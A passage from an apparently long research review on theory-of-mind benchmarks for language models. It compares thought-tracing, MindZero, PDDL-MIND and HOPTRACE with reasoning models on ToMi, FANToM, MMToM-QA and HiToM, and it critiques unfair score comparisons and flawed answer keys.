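### Training a model to keep several hypotheses

*MindZero* itself moves the work from answering to training. A model reads a series of actions and writes several hypotheses about the person, with a probability for each. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to this formula:

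R = Σ qᵢ log[P(a | mᵢ, s) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a hypothesis, qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it, a is the actions so far, and s is the situations in which they happened. The first sum rewards the model for assigning probability to hypotheses that are plausible beforehand and make the actions likely. The second rewards it for spreading probability across the hypotheses. For a fixed set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to P(a | mᵢ, s) × P(mᵢ), as in Bayes' rule. A planning program or another language model supplies these two probabilities, so nobody has to label what the person was thinking.

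After training, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored between 72.7 and 77.8 on MMToM-QA, using about as much compute as a direct answer. These scores are higher than those of thought-tracing with any of the six models, but the comparison isn't fair because thought-tracing uses no training. The trained models were trained on 4,866 examples built from the benchmark's own training episodes, with answer options designed to resemble the test.

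The comparison between using several hypotheses and only one is more relevant to thought-tracing. The researchers tested this in a simulated home, where an assistant has to guess what someone is doing and help before they finish. A trained Qwen3 4B sped up the tasks by 19.1% with several hypotheses and by 10.3% with one. The speedup was only 5.2% when the researchers removed the part of the reward that encourages spread.

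So keeping several hypotheses can help a lot when an assistant has to act early and a wrong guess wastes time. This experiment didn't test whether four hypotheses help thought-tracing answer questions about a finished story. The 5.2% result also suggests that having several hypotheses doesn't help if the model puts all its confidence in one. Thought-tracing runs a similar risk when resampling fills its four places with copies of the same idea.

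### Tracking the story with a program

Yi and colleagues went further than the perception notes by moving event tracking out of the language model. Their system, PDDL-MIND, uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation that gives planning programs the possible actions and their effects. They wrote one set of rules for moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping and speaking. To open a container, for instance, a person must be where it is, and afterward the person has seen everything inside.

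The system calls a language model three times. The model translates the setting into this notation in the first call and the events in the second. An ordinary program then carries out each action the rules allow, skips the others, and records what everyone has seen or heard. In the third call, the language model reads the record and answers the question with chain-of-thought.

GPT-4o scored 88.3 on MMToM-QA this way, against 61.4 with chain-of-thought alone and 82.5 for people. On goal questions, its score rose from 43.5 to 85.7. Translating the events without running the program reached 77.4, so more than half of the improvement came from turning the story into a clean list of actions. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test keeping track of events. That agrees with the thought-tracing experiments, where recording what people perceive was also the most valuable step.

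Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors, from MMToM-QA and a second benchmark involving several people. In 27 of them, including the mistake about Karen and the chips, the record was correct but the model still drew the wrong conclusion. The method also works only where somebody can write the rules in advance. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules, the MMToM-QA score dropped to 74.9.

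Yi and colleagues also compare their results with thought-tracing's, at 88.3 to 69.0 on MMToM-QA and 80.0 to 54.7 on FANToM. They took the thought-tracing scores from Kim and colleagues, whose GPT-4o got them with chain-of-thought added. Neither pair is like for like:

- **MMToM-QA:** Kim and colleagues used 200 questions with letters for names. Yi and colleagues drew on the full benchmark with ordinary names, so their model could use common sense about where people keep salmon or wine glasses.
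- **FANToM:** The 54.7 is an all-questions score, while the 80.0 is an average over individual questions. A model that averages 80 could easily have an all-questions score below 54.7.

Yi and colleagues note that the two FANToM measures differ, but their table puts scores from both in the same column, so the FANToM figures don't show which method is better. They also describe the table's human score, 87.5, as a per-question average, although the graduate students in the original FANToM study got it on the all-questions measure. The gap on MMToM-QA is probably large enough that it would remain in a fair comparison.

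The same table includes Social World Models, a 2026 project that Kim co-authored. The method converts a story into a structured record of people, actions, observations and mental states before a model answers. When the reasoning model o3 wrote the record and GPT-4o answered, it scored 69.2 on MMToM-QA, almost the same as thought-tracing with chain-of-thought.

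## How do reasoning models do on these tests, and has that changed?

Kim and colleagues also tested reasoning models on the benchmarks. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. By February 2025, when the preprint came out, the models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but their results on belief questions were uneven. The experiments used o1, o1-mini, DeepSeek R1, a preview of QwQ 32B and o3-mini, although the abstract mentions the larger o3.

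OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model writes before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints Kim and colleagues' scores, shown below. The first three columns are for ParaphrasedToMi, and the FANToM column gives all-questions scores.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
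|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 | 28.3 | 76.5 |
| o1, medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 30.2 | 76.0 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 37.9 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 1.9 | 69.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 51.5 |

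At low effort, o3-mini did about equally well on both kinds of belief question. At high effort, it got almost every false-belief question right and most true-belief questions wrong. The gain and the loss were both 37 points, so the average stayed the same. A program that always named an object's first location would show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Extra reasoning seems to have made o3-mini favor the first location without making it better at telling who had missed a change. QwQ tended to name the object's current location instead.

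Kim and colleagues write that true-belief scores get worse as reasoning effort increases. De Haan and colleagues point out that this isn't true of o1, whose score rose from 37.0 to 49.0. According to the preprint, o1 does best on FANToM at low effort, but this conflicts with the scores in the table. On MMToM-QA, more effort added 16.5 points for o3-mini and nothing for o1.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

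On ParaphrasedToMi, every reasoning model wrote more for belief questions than for factual questions, and the models nearly always got the factual questions right. They also wrote more when they got a belief question wrong than when they got one right. R1's wrong answers averaged 9.69 separate thoughts, compared with 6.21 for its correct answers, with a new thought counted each time the model switched to a different line of reasoning. Earlier work on R1 had linked frequent switching to errors, on the theory that the model abandons ideas before working them out.

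The pattern almost disappeared on MMToM-QA, where R1 averaged 6.83 thoughts in wrong answers and 6.45 in correct ones. Correct answers there were about as long as wrong ones, or longer. Even on ParaphrasedToMi, the switching may not have caused the errors, because a hard question would produce both more switching and more mistakes.

### The comparison with thought-tracing

Kim and colleagues claim more than their scores support when they say that models with thought-tracing significantly outperform the reasoning models on every benchmark, except for o1 on MMToM-QA. With the trace alone, GPT-4o scored 76.0 on ParaphrasedToMi, three points above o1 at high effort, a gap small enough to be chance. On FANToM, it scored 41.5, ahead of o1 and R1 by about two conversations but behind o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, which scored 44.4. GPT-4o's lead on FANToM is convincing only with chain-of-thought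 added to the trace, which raised its score to 54.7.

The best result with thought-tracing on MMToM-QA was 69.0, which is below o1 at every effort level. It is also below o3-mini at high effort, an exception that Kim and colleagues don't mention. Much of o1's lead came from questions about goals, on which it scored between 57.1 and 60.2, while no model with thought-tracing scored above 46.9.

The claim is weaker still for the other models. R1 scored 37.9 on FANToM, more than double Llama's best score with thought-tracing (17.0) and also above Qwen's (32.1). The preprint does show that GPT-4o with thought-tracing could compete with the reasoning models of early 2025, sometimes with far fewer output tokens. On MMToM-QA, it matched o3-mini at medium effort with less than half as many.

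### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Kim and colleagues infer from these results that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning, which would need its own training. This is hard to establish without testing the same model before and after training on mathematics and programming. They did not test DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, and they acknowledge that the developers have not released the training data.

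The closest available comparison, o1 at high effort against GPT-4o answering directly, suggests some carry-over. o1 led by 13.5 points on ParaphrasedToMi, 26.8 on FANToM and 20.0 on MMToM-QA. This isn't a clean test, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

De Haan and colleagues use the same scores to argue that reasoning helps. The two teams disagree largely because they use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare reasoning models with ordinary models that use chain-of-thought or a trace, whereas de Haan's team compares them with ordinary models answering directly. On FANToM, GPT-4o's score rose from 11.1 to 40.7 when it was told to reason step by step. So writing out the reasoning clearly helped, but training a model to do it unprompted may have added little more.

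### Why true-belief questions go wrong

The true-belief failures look like a side effect of the training, but there are other possible causes, including errors in the answer key. ParaphrasedToMi takes its stories from ToMi. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program that tracks who saw what to recompute ToMi's answers to questions about what one person thinks another believes. The program's answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that ToMi marks as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68.0% of the 1,448 that it marks as not requiring it, which roughly correspond to true-belief questions.

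If ParaphrasedToMi inherited these errors, a model that reasoned perfectly would still lose points, almost all of them on true-belief questions. But the errors could explain only part of the problem, because o3-mini scored 28.5, far below 68.

A model may also recognize the type of test and give the usual answer. In a story by de Haan and colleagues, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin then moves it to the top of a suitcase, where Adu can see it when he comes back. Claude, with its thinking mode on, called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan's team suspects that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. Another possible explanation is that Claude had learned that people in such stories are nearly always mistaken. Claude made the same error with thinking off, so the extra reasoning didn't cause it.

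The bias predates reasoning models. In the 2023 FANToM study, chain-of-thought made models less likely to list people who didn't know a fact, but made most of them more likely to leave out people who did. Thought-tracing shifted GPT-4o in the same direction. Asking a model to work out who missed what seems to make it overestimate how much people missed, even without reasoning training.

### Two later studies

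In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models from the same families. Qwen3 8B and 32B provide the cleanest comparison, because each can run with reasoning on or off. The models were tested on three benchmarks. HiToM has nested beliefs up to four people deep, and some of its characters lie. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including emotions.

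The reasoning models scored higher in all five pairings on ToMBench, but lower in all five on ToMATO and in three of five on HiToM. On HiToM, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 55.8 to 48.1 and raised Qwen3 32B's from 58.6 to 68.0.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions. In their tests, o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8 at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 at the highest, while effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks. R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When they stopped Qwen3 8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose to 70.6.

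These results may simply reflect a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. At about four characters per token, a response would reach the cap at roughly 8,000 characters, which is where R1's errors are concentrated. A model that was cut off before answering would get no credit, however good its reasoning was. Stopping it at 1,500 tokens would then help by ensuring that it answered. This is conjecture, but the cap could also explain o3's decline at high effort.

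HiToM's official answers are also inconsistent. Its released data includes each question twice, with different prompts, and You and colleagues found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 with four nested beliefs. A model that gave the same answer to both copies of every question could not score above 88.5% overall.

Gong and colleagues' other main claim is that reasoning models match answer options instead of working out the answer. When they removed HiToM's options, R1's score rose from 54.9 to 69.1. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 48.1 to 62.9 with reasoning on but fell from 55.7 to 51.0 with it off. In an example they print, the model searches through the options for one it can justify. Hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have several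 reasonable answers without the options.

Options don't affect all models this way. In later tests by You and colleagues, adding seven options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0 to 92.4 and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2 to 30.0.

De Haan and colleagues ran smaller tests on GPT-5, R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. All did almost perfectly on standard psychological tests of false belief. The researchers also wrote 14 questions based on small changes to stories that had confused GPT-3. They gave half credit for near misses or corrected answers. Claude earned 10 points with thinking on and 7 with it off.

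In one example from De Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but changed its answer to toys when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that reasoning makes it use that ability more reliably. The example fits this conclusion well, but a three-point difference on 14 questions is weak evidence for it.

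Results were also mixed in the *MindZero* tests on MMToM-QA, where reasoning mode helped GPT-5.2 but not Qwen3 235B. Together, these studies show that reasoning doesn't always help with theory of mind, but they don't show that it usually hurts.

### FANToM in 2026

The all-questions score on FANToM has risen a lot since 2023, when the best model without chain-of-thought, GPT-4, scored 12.3. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The rerun used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, and a small language model graded the answers instead of the original text-matching rules. The new grader may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

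The human score is still higher, at 87.5, but it means only that students got everything right on 28 of 32 question sets, each answered by one student. With so few sets, the true human score could plausibly be from the low 70s to the mid-90s. The students also skipped the yes/no questions, which the models had to get right, so the comparison favours people.

Flaws in the benchmark cause some of the remaining errors. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina joins later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

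Other errors are real, and they include both overestimating and underestimating what people know. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left someone off a list of people who knew something because he had never explicitly confirmed it, even though he had heard the conversation. Leaving people off these lists was a fairly persistent problem, and it resembles the older models' failures on true beliefs.

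### Longer chains of belief

In October 2026, You and colleagues published a harder test, with 1,800 questions about chains of up to five people, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. They first showed that many existing questions of this kind are easier than they look. For a question that names k people, they find the latest event that settles what the first person believes, then the latest event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on down the chain. This gives a list of events s₁ to sₖ. The effective order of the question is the number of different events in the list:

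r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|

In the celery story, "Where does Alice think Bob thinks the celery is?" involves two nested beliefs, but its effective order is 1 because both depend on the same event, Alice putting the celery in the basket while Bob was there. "Where does Bob think Alice thinks it is?" has an effective order of 2, because Bob's own belief comes from moving the celery and his view of Alice's belief comes from the earlier event. Only 2.5% of HiToM's questions about four nested beliefs have an effective order of 4.

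In 1,000 of the new questions, the effective order equals the number of people named. Four models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) answered these questions directly, and their average score fell from 73.5% on questions naming one person to 20.0% on those naming four. Twenty human participants, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the four-person questions right.

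With chain-of-thought, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1% on the full set of 1,800. HOPTRACE, a method that combines a prompt with a program, raised these scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. The model reads the story once and writes a list of records, each giving a location for the object, who learned of it, and who knows they did. The program then searches backward for the latest record that covers the whole chain of people in the question. For example, to find where Bob thinks Alice thinks the celery is, the program skips the record of Bob's move, which Alice doesn't know about, and stops at the record that places the celery in the basket.

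The program answered all 90 sampled questions correctly when given correct records, compared with 73.1% when models wrote the records. The errors on that sample therefore came from turning the story into records. You et al. did not include thought-tracing in their comparison.

The main runs did not request extended thinking, and turning it on made a large difference. With thinking, direct answers averaged 60.5% on four-person questions and 57.9% on five-person ones, compared with 39.3% and 34.8% for chain-of-thought without extended thinking. HOPTRACE with thinking reached 83.2% and 85.8%. These results are better evidence than either earlier study that reasoning now helps models track beliefs.

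The thinking results cover only questions with these long chains of beliefs, so they don't show whether the trade-off between false and true beliefs has gone away. The last belief in each chain goes back to one of the earliest events in the story, so a model can sometimes answer correctly just by naming an early location. A bias like o3-mini's toward an object's first location could therefore have raised scores on this test.
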